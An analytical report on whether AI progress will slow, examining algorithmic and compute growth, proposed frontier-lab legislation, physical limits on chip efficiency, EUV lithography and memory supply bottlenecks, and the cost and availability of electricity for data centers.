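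How much a slowdown in compute growth slows the growth of the time horizon depends heavily on whether algorithms slow down too. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *From AGI to ASI* that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three to six each year. Suppose algorithms improve 3× a year and compute growth drops from 4× to 1.5× a year because spending stops growing. If algorithms keep improving at the same rate, the combined gain falls from 12× to 4.5× a year, and the time horizon doubles every 12 months. If algorithms slow down as much as compute does, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon doubles only every 24 months.

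The model also assumes there is no feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development without more compute. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper behind the trend, predicted that compute limits would slow progress somewhat and that more work on algorithms would partly make up for it. It also predicted that AI would probably automate a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. OpenAI's o1 model, from late 2024, had a time horizon of 39 minutes, and the time horizon of the best models grew about sixfold in the nine months to January 2026. Extending that growth to December 2026 gives 11 to 31 hours, depending on whether the time horizon doubles every seven months or every three and a half. So the assumption that AI does little to speed up its own development is getting harder to defend.

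The sixfold gain also counts against strict proportionality, because it is about twice the earlier growth rate and there is no sign that compute growth doubled at the same time. The LessWrong discussion *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that a new training method may have brought a one-off gain of about a year. It still predicts that progress will slow later because of cost, since a 5-gigawatt data center would cost about $200 billion. A compute slowdown would probably delay capability milestones, but by less than the model of Whitfill and colleagues implies.

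Even if spending stopped growing, AI would keep getting cheaper to use. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms together cut the cost of a task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Many more people could then afford what only the richest labs can do now, even if the best models improved slowly.

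### A slowdown by law

Governments could also use policy to slow AI development. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined legislation for frontier labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. A lab would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors.

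The waiting period would not directly limit how many chips a lab can buy or how large a training run can be. If experimental compute sets the pace of research, as in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the wait would have little effect. It would matter more if AI models were doing much of the research, because it would delay each new model's work on its successor by two or three months.

A government with the power to block training could limit the size of runs directly. Unlike an economic limit, such a block need not stop companies from building data centers, because they could still use them to serve customers. If a government froze the size of training runs for two years while the world's AI compute kept growing 2.5× a year, a lab using the same share of world compute as before could then train a model with about six times as much compute. So a policy limit could delay the trend without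 changing where it ends up, unless the rules also discouraged companies from building data centers.

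## How close is AI hardware to the limits set by physics?

If AI budgets stop growing, better chips will have to provide nearly all further growth in compute, so it matters how much more chips can improve before they reach physical limits.

### The Landauer bound

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

E = k × T × ln 2

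The Landauer bound, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, it is 2.87 × 10^−21 joules. Experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012, according to Markov. The bound applies only to erasing, so a computer that kept all its intermediate results could in principle use less energy. Some superconducting circuits at 4 K already do, though they apparently fail to scale up.

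Ordinary chips discard information with every calculation, and physics sets a minimum energy for each bit lost. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates that an ideal 16-bit operation loses about 16 bits and a more realistic one 64, so the minimum is roughly 0.5 to 2 × 10^−19 joules per operation. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. If efficiency has kept improving 1.28× a year, a 2026 chip uses about 0.26 picojoules, or 1 million to 6 million times the minimum. At the same pace, reaching the minimum would take around 60 years.

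### The cost of moving data

Conventional chips will reach their limits much sooner, partly because they use so much energy moving numbers. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) collects typical figures for energy use, which the table converts to values per 16-bit number.

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| One calculation | 0.15 |
| Sending the number across the chip | 10 |
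| Sending it to another chip | 16–160 |
| Reading it from the main memory | 80 |

A chip that fetched a new number from memory for every calculation would use more than 500 times as much energy fetching as calculating. Programmers therefore try to reuse each number many times before fetching another.

Most of this energy goes into charging wires. Charging a wire takes ½ × C × V² of energy, where C is its capacitance and V the voltage. A centimetre of wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads, so charging it to 0.7 volts takes about half a picojoule, whatever the size of the transistors at either end. Smaller transistors reduce the energy needed for arithmetic, but an H100 is still nearly 3 centimetres across, and the capacitance per centimetre of wire hardly changed between 2007 and 2022.

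Ho and colleagues estimated the best that a conventional chip could ever do by adding the two main costs, switching transistors and charging wires:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

Q is the energy of one switch, N is the number of transistors that switch (with one wire each), C is now the capacitance per metre of wire, and L is the average wire length. Q has to be perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer bound, or heat would flip bits at random. N is at least 30 for a bare 4-bit multiplier and could be 3,000 once the chip includes control circuits. The voltage V could fall to between 0.1 and 0.6 volts.

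Drawing values at random from such ranges gave a central estimate for the ceiling of about 200 times the H100's efficiency, with a typical error of a factor of five either way. If 2026 chips are on trend, efficiency could still rise about 77-fold from there. That is six doublings, which would last until about 2044 at the current pace. Processor speeds, disk density and steam plants all stalled with less than one and a half doublings left, so by that standard chip efficiency is not yet close to its ceiling.

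The estimate leaves out optical links, chips that compute inside their memory, and circuits that recover energy instead of losing it as heat. Any of these could move the limit, as hollow cores did for optical fibre.

A limit on energy efficiency would also limit how far the price of compute could fall. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, and five years of electricity for it cost about $3,000. Even if the chips were free, compute would be only 11 times cheaper. Any further fall would have to come from better efficiency or cheaper power.

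### Loose limits and tight ones

Markov calls a limit loose if it is too far away to constrain real machines, and the Landauer bound is one example. Two calculations from basic physical constants produced even looser limits, under which Moore's law could have continued for another 150 or 600 years. The industry's own roadmap at the time projected another 10 to 20 years, for both technical and economic reasons.

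The tightest limit in his review comes from the time signals take to travel. In t steps, a signal on a flat chip can reach only about t² processors, and each can do at most t steps of work, so together they can do at most about t³ steps. A calculation that takes T steps on one processor therefore needs at least about T^(1/3) steps on a flat chip, however many processors share it. For a trillion-step calculation, that minimum is about 10,000 steps. Stacking processors in three dimensions lowers the minimum to about T^(1/4), or 1,000 steps for the same calculation.

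Engineers have avoided some limits by changing the designs they applied to. They learned to print patterns finer than the wavelength of the light they used, and they got around the leakage that had ended Dennard scaling. To reduce leakage, they raised the transistor's channel into a fin and wrapped the gate around it, which gave the gate better control and allowed a thicker insulator. By the figures of Ho and colleagues, 80 billion of the older flat transistors would leak about 520 watts, three-quarters of an H100's power budget, while the same number of fin transistors would leak about a hundredth of a watt.

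Forecasters have also been too optimistic. The industry roadmap once projected 10 GHz processors at the 45 nm node, but chipmakers delivered 3 to 4 GHz. Markov blames forecasters for assuming solutions that nobody had yet developed.

### The ceilings in GATE

Economists who model AI have to put a number on these limits. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI could change the economy, slows progress in hardware as it nears a maximum:

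growth rate = g × (log Hmax − log H) / (log Hmax − log H0)

H is the compute that a dollar of hardware buys, H0 is its starting value, and g is the growth that research would achieve without a ceiling. The fraction is the share of doublings left before the ceiling. GATE sets the ceiling at 10^23 FLOP a year per dollar, 100,000 times what a dollar of H100s provides. If g stayed at the recent 1.49× a year, actual growth would slow to 1.33× after ten years and 1.22× after twenty.

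That ceiling is probably too high to matter. At the best efficiency that Ho and colleagues think likely, a dollar's worth of such hardware would use nearly $10 of electricity a year, compared with 2 cents for an H100. Electricity costs would stop compute from getting cheaper well before chip prices reached their minimum.

GATE also puts a ceiling on how efficient software can become, because researchers know that many standard algorithms are already about as fast as any method can be. A slowdown in software would have a wider effect than one in hardware, since better software speeds up every chip already installed, while better hardware helps only new purchases. Both ceilings are assumptions that users of the model can change.

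### Have chips stopped improving?

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI known for his work on low-precision arithmetic, thinks AI hardware has already reached the limits that matter. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he argued that graphics processors (GPUs), the most common AI chips, reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. He wrote that chipmakers have since relied on one-time improvements, such as special circuits for matrix arithmetic, faster memory, and lower-precision numbers (16 bits, then 8, then 4). He expected the gains from better connections between the chips in a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027.

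His physical argument is about moving data. Large memories on a chip are slower than small ones made with the same technology because their data has to travel further to the circuits that calculate. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but do much less for moving data, so designers now give almost all of a chip's area to memory. He thought it would be easy to build a chip that does 10 exaflops (10^19 operations a second), thousands of times as many as an H100, but that the speed would be useless because the memory could not supply data fast enough.

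Dettmers also made an argument about cost. Each equal improvement in an AI model takes several times as much compute as the last. While GPUs improved exponentially, they offset this growth in compute, and costs rose roughly linearly. Without better GPUs, costs rise exponentially, and he concluded that there were "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". He called further steps physically infeasible, but he described a steeply rising cost, which is closer to a mixed ending.

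Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and the cloud company Together AI, replied that developers are wasting most of their chips' capacity. According to Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), a summary of his essay, leading training runs often use only about 20 percent of a chip's theoretical speed, and inference often uses less than 10 percent. Fu expected better software and 4-bit training to recover much of the unused speed. He added that the models of 2025 had been trained on old hardware, so they were a poor guide to what the newest clusters could do.

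The spare capacity Fu describes is real, but developers can gain from it only once. Raising utilization from 20 to 100 percent would multiply useful training compute by five, which is one year of growth at the recent pace, and nobody reaches 100 percent. In The MAD Podcast's debate *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers again blamed data movement and Fu again pointed to unused capacity. They may partly be describing the same idle circuits, since a chip waiting for data counts as underused.

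Measured prices support some of what Dettmers wrote. Compute per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, and the jump with Nvidia's Blackwell chips may be another one-off, though chips improved for decades through a series of one-off gains. Prices could also fall without any new physics, since Google already gets far more compute per dollar from its own chips than the average buyer does.

His forecast about scaling has done worse so far. The first of his two years is over, and the world's AI compute grew 2.6× over the latest year. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis put the data centers under construction at 60 gigawatts and expected 50 gigawatts to be added in 2027. Scaling would end on his schedule only if builders abandoned much of this construction. But most of the growth in compute comes from spending, so it does not refute his claim that each further step will cost much more.

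### The latency limit on a training run

Even a company with unlimited chips could not make a training run as large as it liked, because some of the steps must happen in sequence. A model learns from text in batches. Each batch passes forward through the model's layers and corrections pass back before the next batch can start. The chips have to stop and exchange results at every layer. Developers can spread this delay over more text by making the batches bigger, but beyond a certain size the extra text adds little to what the model learns. Larger runs therefore need more batches in sequence.

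In 2024 Epoch AI considered an example with 300 million H100s and batches of 60 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The largest training run these chips could finish within nine months was 7 × 10^30 FLOP. By Epoch AI's rules of thumb for the size of the model and its training data, that run would take about 80 million batches, which leaves 0.3 seconds for each. Exchanging results between chips takes about 0.4 milliseconds per layer, so in a model with more than 700 layers, communication alone would take up the whole 0.3 seconds.

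After allowing for uncertainty, Epoch AI expected latency to cap training runs at between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP, which is 15 to 500 times the largest run it thought feasible by 2030. If runs kept growing 4× a year from there, they would reach the cap between 2032 and 2034.

The speed of light accounts for little of the delay between servers. Epoch AI allowed 5 microseconds for each hop, enough time for light to travel a kilometre through fibre, and most data centers are shorter than that. Engineers could shorten the delay with direct links between servers, larger servers or more efficient communication software. Larger models may also be able to learn from larger batches, which would raise the limit about tenfold. In some experiments, researchers removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with little loss of quality. Future models might therefore need fewer layers, though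 nobody has shown this for models trained from scratch.

### Could the most distant limits matter this century?

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu, two of Ho's co-authors, considered whether AI could push world economic growth above 30 percent a year. Some critics object that fundamental physical limits would soon stop such growth. Erdil and Besiroglu replied that these critics never convincingly calculate how much growth the limits would allow. The two put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

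Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, supplied a calculation. The time until energy use hits a limit is

t = k / r

where r is the yearly growth rate and k is the natural logarithm of how many times larger energy use can become. Because of the logarithm, a limit that is ten times further away adds only 2.3 to k, whereas a fivefold increase in r cuts the time to a fifth. For the waste-heat bound, the point at which the heat from human energy use would bring Earth's surface to boiling, energy use can grow about 11,000-fold, so k is about 9.3. At 3 percent growth, the recent rate for electricity, that takes about 310 years. Nachtrieb and Smith think AI could raise the rate to 15 percent, which would cut it to about 62 years.

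The 62-year estimate assumes that all energy use grows as fast as AI's, starting now. By their own figures, AI used 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, which is less than 2 of the 633 exajoules of energy the world uses each year. From that level, AI would need about a century of 15 percent annual growth to reach the same limit. They also expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050, but if other uses keep growing at nearly 3 percent a year, that would happen closer to 2060.

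Physics could still limit how long an economic explosion lasts, even if it would not prevent one from starting. If energy use grew 30 percent a year along with the economy, it would use up the 11,000-fold margin in about 35 years. Growth that fast for that long would be extraordinary, but it could not continue unless economic growth came to require much less energy.

GATE has a stricter limit on heat. It caps the world's compute at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year, which is what highly efficient chips could do with 1 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. That is about 80 times the energy people use now. If AI's power use grew 15 percent a year, it would reach that level in about 70 years. If instead compute grows 2.6× a year and efficiency 1.28×, power use doubles every year and reaches it around 2040. Spending would reach its limit first, because at its recent growth of 70 percent a year it would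 equal all of today's world output by about 2035.

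## Can chip factories keep up with AI demand?

Chip factories are falling behind AI demand. TSMC, which makes most of the leading AI chips, said on its October results call that it expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). Demand exceeded what TSMC could make even after the company allowed for customers who might lack the money or electricity to use the chips.

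### From EUV tool to AI chip

An AI chip starts in a machine that prints patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, called EUV tools. Lasers hit tiny droplets of tin, which give off the light, and mirrors direct it via a stencil to a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Each trip of a wafer through the tool is called a pass. A 3 nm wafer has about 70 printed layers, of which EUV tools print about 20 and older machines print the rest.

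The factory then cuts the wafer into processors. Other companies, mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the memory chips and stack them into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). One stack of the newest kind sends the processor about 2.5 terabytes of data a second. Ordinary memory along the same length of the processor's edge would send about a tenth of a terabyte, too little to keep the processor busy. HBM needs about three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary memory, and the newest kind nearly four times as many, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026). Finally, a packaging plant mounts the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring. TSMC calls its version of this step CoWoS.

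### How the bottleneck moved

Packaging capacity was scarcest in the first years of the AI boom, and electricity for data centers was the main worry in 2025. By early 2026 the shortage had moved to wafers and memory. Packaging plants and data centers are relatively quick to build, and Amazon has finished some data centers in eight months, but a fab takes two to three years.

Chipmakers had also been meeting AI demand by shifting capacity away from phones and PCs. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose from 58 percent of TSMC's revenue in 2025 (*Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026) to 66 percent in the second quarter of 2026, while phones fell from 29 to 22 percent (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

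That reserve is running out. All the main families of AI chips moved to TSMC's 3 nm process at about the same time, and Chiam and colleagues estimated that AI would take just under 60 percent of its output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. Taking all the rest would then increase AI's supply by only 16 percent. TSMC is partly responsible for the shortage, because its capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began. It is now short of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that house its chipmaking tools, so it is running its lines above their rated capacity and converting 5 nm tools to 3 nm work.

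The shortage of chip packaging may not have eased as much as people thought. In March, Chiam and colleagues described supply as tight but easing. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said it was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, and he welcomed competitors who could take over some of the work.

Memory is in short supply because its makers lost money in 2023 and built no new fabs for three or four years. In a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel said that his research firm, SemiAnalysis, had been predicting a shortage since 2024, because AI models that handle longer texts need more memory. Prices took about a year to reflect this, and memory makers took another three to six months to start on new fabs. Patel did not expect those fabs to add much supply until late 2027 or 2028.

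In the meantime, AI companies are outbidding other buyers. Patel put memory at about 30 percent of the 2026 capital spending of the largest technology companies. He estimated that the memory in an iPhone now costs Apple about $150, up from about $50, and expected worldwide phone sales to fall from 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026. In an article that month, his firm assumed a smaller drop of 10 to 15 percent in sales of consumer devices. Even a 50 percent drop would free only about 14 percent of the world's memory, and a 10 percent drop about 3 percent.

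### How many gigawatts can EUV tools support?

Patel thinks that new fabs will relieve the cleanroom shortage and that EUV tools will become the bottleneck by 2028 or 2029. He worked out how many tools it takes to supply a gigawatt of AI capacity, meaning data centers full of AI chips that together draw a billion watts. His example uses Nvidia's Rubin chips, which are new in 2026.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
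|---|---|---|
| Passes for processors | 55,000 wafers at 3 nm × 20 passes | 1.1 million |
| Passes for everything else | 6,000 wafers at 5 nm and 170,000 memory wafers | about 0.9 million |
| Passes per gigawatt | 1.1 million + 0.9 million | about 2 million |
| Passes per tool per year | 75 an hour × 8,760 hours × 90% uptime | about 590,000 |
| Tools per gigawatt per year | 2 million / 590,000 | about 3.5 |
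| Tools in 2030 | 250–300 in early 2026, then 70 a year rising to 100 | about 700 |
| Ceiling in 2030 | 700 / 3.5 | 200 gigawatts a year |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would use about a quarter of the 200-gigawatt ceiling. AI could never have all of that capacity, because chips for phones, PCs and cars also need EUV tools.

ASML's tools make up a small share of the cost of AI capacity. Three and a half tools, which can supply a gigawatt of capacity every year, cost about $1.2 billion, while the gigawatt costs about $50 billion. Because the tools last about a decade, they add only about $120 million to the cost of each gigawatt. If ASML charged ten times as much, a gigawatt would cost about 2 percent more.

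Phones have little 3 nm capacity left to give up to AI chips. Chiam and colleagues estimate the 3 nm wafers for phones at 437,000 in 2026. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, all of them would supply about 8 gigawatts of AI chips, which would still need memory and packaging.

### ASML's new plans

Patel expected ASML to make about 70 EUV tools in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030, even if it expanded very aggressively. Four months later, ASML (2026) announced that it had capacity for about 65 tools in 2026, would add 30 percent for 2027, and was looking into another 30 percent for 2028. These increases would bring capacity to about 85 tools in 2027 and 110 in 2028, so ASML could pass Patel's 2030 figure two years early.

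In October ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that even this would not fully meet demand in 2027 and 2028, and that the company was looking for ways to add more than the extra 30 percent in 2028. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that some customers had asked about placing orders for 2029 and 2030.

The 30 percent increases apply to standard "low-NA" EUV tools, the kind in Patel's estimate, and to immersion tools, an older design that uses deep-ultraviolet light and prints many of the remaining layers. ASML can make about 130 immersion tools in 2026. The increases do not cover High-NA EUV tools, a newer type that prints finer patterns. ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* describes Intel using them for certain layers of one processor. TSMC does not plan to adopt them until 2030,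 so they will add little before then.

The new plans raise Patel's ceiling only slightly, because most of the tools that will be running in 2030 already exist or were in his forecast. If ASML makes 110 tools a year from 2028 onward, there will be about 755 in 2030, enough for about 215 gigawatts a year. If it keeps increasing production by 30 percent a year, there will be about 865, enough for almost 250 gigawatts a year.

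Before 2030, AI demand could catch up with the number of chips the tools can make. The table below starts from the 50 gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects data centers to add in 2027. It assumes that annual additions double every year, roughly the recent pace, and that ASML's output levels off at 110 tools a year.

| Year | EUV tools installed | Most AI capacity they could supply (gigawatts a year) | AI capacity added, if it doubles yearly (gigawatts) |
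|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 425 | 120 | 50 |
| 2028 | 535 | 155 | 100 |
| 2029 | 645 | 185 | 200 |
| 2030 | 755 | 215 | 400 |

On these assumptions, EUV tools run short in 2029, or slightly earlier if a quarter of them are still used to make chips for phones and PCs. After that, the number of tools would grow about 17 percent a year. If chips also kept getting 1.28 times as energy-efficient each year, and a gigawatt still needed the same number of wafers, the compute added each year would grow about 1.5× annually, compared with about 2.5× now.

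Faster tools would delay the shortage, but Patel left them out to keep his arithmetic simple. ASML is working to double the power of its light source, and it sells upgrades for tools that customers already own. With demand doubling every year, though, a 30 percent gain in speed across every tool would delay the shortage by less than five months.

Chipmakers could also make AI chips on older 7 nm lines, which don't need EUV, as Chinese companies do. Patel thinks this could happen if compute becomes scarce enough, but that the chips would be much worse than their arithmetic speed suggests. Each chip does less, so a model has to run on more of them and data has to cross the slow links between them. As evidence, he cites two generations of Nvidia chips that differ about 20-fold in speed on some tasks. But he also says both generations were made with the same manufacturing process, so the gap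 must come from design. A modern design on an old process might therefore do better than he expects, although he says some of the newest features would not fit.

Money could run short before chipmaking tools do. At $50 billion per gigawatt, adding 200 gigawatts of AI capacity in a year would cost $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of the world's annual economic output.

### Why suppliers expand cautiously

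A chipmaker has to commit to building a fab years before it knows whether anyone will need it, and has to pay for it either way. The equipment lasts a long time, and some EUV tools that ASML shipped in 2020 will probably still be printing chips in 2030. Memory makers remember 2023, when they had too much capacity and lost money.

Customers' forecasts are not much help. Wei said he believes each customer tells him the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". If several AI companies each plan to win the same market, their orders add up to more than the market will need. TSMC therefore checks the progress of customers' data centers, down to the buildings and racks, to make sure its chips do not end up in storage. According to Patel, when AI labs ask for a certain amount, Nvidia plans for slightly less, and each supplier further down the chain plans for less again, in some cases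 half.

An example with invented numbers shows why a sensible supplier builds less than its customers would like. Suppose a chipmaker would make $20 billion from a new fab if the AI boom lasts and lose $20 billion if the boom ends. It should build the fab only if it thinks the boom has a better than even chance of lasting. But if the boom lasts, the fab's customers would also gain $160 billion from the chips. When their gain is included, the fab is worth building if the boom has a better than one in ten chance of lasting.

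Customers can close that gap by taking on some of the risk. According to Patel, Nvidia got most of TSMC's 3 nm capacity because it committed early to orders it could not cancel. When Google later asked for more capacity, TSMC said it was nearly sold out for 2026.

Higher prices would also give suppliers more reason to expand, but TSMC and ASML have limited their price increases. Wei said a sudden fourfold or fivefold increase would put his customers out of business. Patel says ASML has never raised the price of its tools by more than the tools improved. Memory makers raised prices sharply, and they are now expanding faster. Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary of ASML's July results call, reports that ASML expected its 2026 sales of machines to memory makers to grow more than 75 percent, compared with more than 25 percent for makers of advanced processors. Memory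 makers are probably growing faster partly because they had built so little before.

ASML could not expand production quickly even if it wanted to. Each EUV tool contains about 18 very precise mirrors. Most come from the German company Zeiss, where Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people work on them. The tool must align successive layers to within about 3 nanometres while the wafer and the stencil move at high speed in opposite directions. ASML assembles and tests each tool in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there, which takes many months.

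### What TSMC and the memory makers are building

TSMC spent $29.8 billion on factories and equipment in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. In January 2026 it budgeted $52 to $56 billion for the year, and in July it raised that to $60 to $64 billion, about 50 percent more than in 2025. In October it raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth to 44 percent but left the budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Analysts expect $75 to $90 billion in 2027.

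Chip supply will grow more slowly than these budgets suggest. TSMC told investors in January that the equipment needed to make a thousand wafers a month costs substantially more at 2 nm than at 3 nm, and will cost more again at the next node. Its total capacity has historically grown by only 5 to 9 percent a year, though most of the new capacity will now go to advanced chips.

张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports that TSMC has about 25 construction projects under way. A new 3 nm fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, should start production in the first half of 2027, the second Arizona fab in the third quarter of 2027, and another Tainan fab in the first half of 2028. A fab in Japan will follow in 2028. In July TSMC also promised another $100 billion for Arizona, for a total of $265 billion, but gave no timetable, and Wei said the schedule would depend on the market.

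Memory makers have fewer ways to add capacity before their new fabs open. Micron bought a fab from a Taiwanese company that made older kinds of chips, and SK Hynix and Samsung are getting more output from their existing sites. AI buyers also have to compete harder for that output, because ordinary memory has become so expensive that it now earns its makers about as much as HBM does. Memory makers therefore have less reason to switch wafers to HBM unless AI companies pay more for it.

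### Is this a physical limit?

Manufacturing capacity, not physics, limits how many AI chips the world can make in a year. TSMC already makes 2 nm chips in volume and could make more with more tools and cleanrooms. The physics of EUV light makes lithography tools hard to build, which is one reason ASML cannot quickly double its output, but ASML is still increasing it.

An economic limit does not fit chipmaking well either. Each new fab costs more than the last, and EUV tools, which first sold for $150 million, will cost about $400 million by 2028. But customers are willing to pay, and some are trying to place orders three or four years ahead. In earlier cases, such as Concorde and the 4 GHz processor, buyers turned down the more advanced product.

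The shortage is therefore mainly a supply lag, which suppliers' caution has made longer. If memory makers had started building in 2024, their new fabs would be opening about now. A supply lag can still slow a trend for years if demand grows faster than supply. With AI demand doubling every year and ASML's output growing 30 percent, the shortage would get worse until demand slowed.

Chip supply would become an economic limit if suppliers stopped expanding because they no longer expected to recover the cost. So far they have kept expanding. ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but said he was not sure whether it would dip before then. A dip in 2028, when many of the new fabs are due to open, could leave memory makers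 with too much capacity again, as in 2023.

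## Does electricity cap AI growth, or only make it dearer?

AI chips also need electricity, and builders can often finish a data center before anyone can supply it with power. The International Energy Agency estimates in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, an average of about 55 gigawatts, or 1.7 percent of all electricity. Their use grew 17 percent that year, and use at data centers built for AI grew 50 percent.

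In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centers' total electricity use would reach about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Doubling in five years means growth of about 16 percent a year, much slower than the AI industry plans to grow. SemiAnalysis expects data centers to add 50 gigawatts in 2027 alone. The main utility in Northern Virginia, the largest American data-center hub, found that its data centers draw about 60 percent of their rated capacity on average. At that rate, the 50 gigawatts would use about 260 terawatt-hours a year, half of the increase the IEA projects by 2030. Even if builders added only 25 gigawatts a year, AI alone would use up that increase by 2030, so the IEA's projection implies that construction will slow down.

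Single training runs are also drawing more power. Epoch AI and EPRI, a utility-funded research institute, estimated in 2025 that the largest run of 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts, compared with the roughly 6 gigawatts New York City uses on average. They expected the power for the largest runs to grow by a factor of 2.2 to 2.9 each year, and thought AI data centers worldwide could plausibly exceed 100 gigawatts by 2030. They did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much.

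### What a gigawatt costs to run

A data center that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours. At $80 per megawatt-hour, roughly what American industrial customers pay on average, that electricity costs $0.7 billion. *Key questions on energy and AI*, an April 2026 IEA report, puts the price of an advanced data center at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including chips, which is $40 to $50 billion per gigawatt. Spread evenly over five years, $50 billion is $10 billion a year. Electricity is then 6.5 percent of the combined yearly cost, so doubling its price would raise that cost by 6.5 percent.

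Unlike the simple version, the table accounts for cooling and electrical losses, which Patel says add 20 to 30 percent to the power the chips draw, and for the return investors want on their money.

| Assumptions | Capital cost per year ($ billion) | Electricity per year ($ billion) | Rise in total cost if power doubles in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion, no losses | 10.0 | 0.70 | 6.5% |
| $50 billion, 25% extra power for cooling and losses | 10.0 | 0.88 | 8.1% |
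| $40 billion, same losses | 8.0 | 0.88 | 9.9% |
| $50 billion, same losses, 10% yearly return for investors | 13.2 | 0.88 | 6.2% |

Patel reaches a similar conclusion from the cost of a single chip. Running an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour over five years, and he estimates that doubling the price of power would raise this to $1.50. On the assumptions in the second row, electricity would have to cost more than $1,000 per megawatt-hour, 13 times the present price, to double the total cost. Aluminium smelters, for which electricity is roughly a third of costs, would close at a much lower price.

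Power will make up a larger share of AI's costs if chips get cheaper. Patel thinks energy could reach 30 percent of the cost of a cluster if buyers switch to chips designed for their own use and Nvidia's profit margins shrink. Supplying power also requires upfront investment. The IEA attributes 20 percent of data-center investment to energy, including grid lines, power plants and backup generators. In 2024 Epoch AI expected the infrastructure for powering a large training run to cost about 40 percent as much as its GPUs by 2030. Electricity would not be the largest cost under any of these estimates.

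Waiting for power is much more expensive than paying extra for it. If a company has bought $50 billion of equipment that lasts five years, each idle month wastes about $0.8 billion, nearly as much as the equipment's electricity costs for a year.

### What a higher price does not hurry

The difficulty is that a data center takes one or two years to build and most of the things that supply it take longer. The IEA gives these typical waits:

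| Item | Wait |
|---|---|
| New data center | 1–2 years |
| Transformer | 2–3 years |
| Gas turbine | about 5 years |
| Grid connection | up to 5–10 years in many places |

Large customers wait in a queue while the grid operator studies whether its lines can carry the extra load and which ones need upgrading. Power plants wait in similar queues, and the same engineers and regulators handle both. In Texas, requests from large customers, about three-quarters of them data centers, rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to more than 230 in January 2026. The state grid's record demand is 85 gigawatts. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind and solar farms, are stalled in queues, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*.

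Many of these projects will never be built. Developers often apply in several places for a single data center, so the queue overstates demand, as chip orders do. The extra applications still do harm, because grid operators cannot easily tell which applicants are serious. Operators are starting to ask for larger deposits and to connect whoever is ready first.

Turbine makers, like memory makers, have reason to expand carefully after years of weak orders. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025. GE Vernova, an American manufacturer, plans to raise its annual capacity from 20 gigawatts in mid-2026 to 24 by 2028. Germany's Siemens Energy plans to go from 17 gigawatts a year in 2024 to 30 between 2028 and 2030 without enlarging its factories. These increases are large for companies that mostly sell to utilities, but small compared with AI demand that doubles every year.

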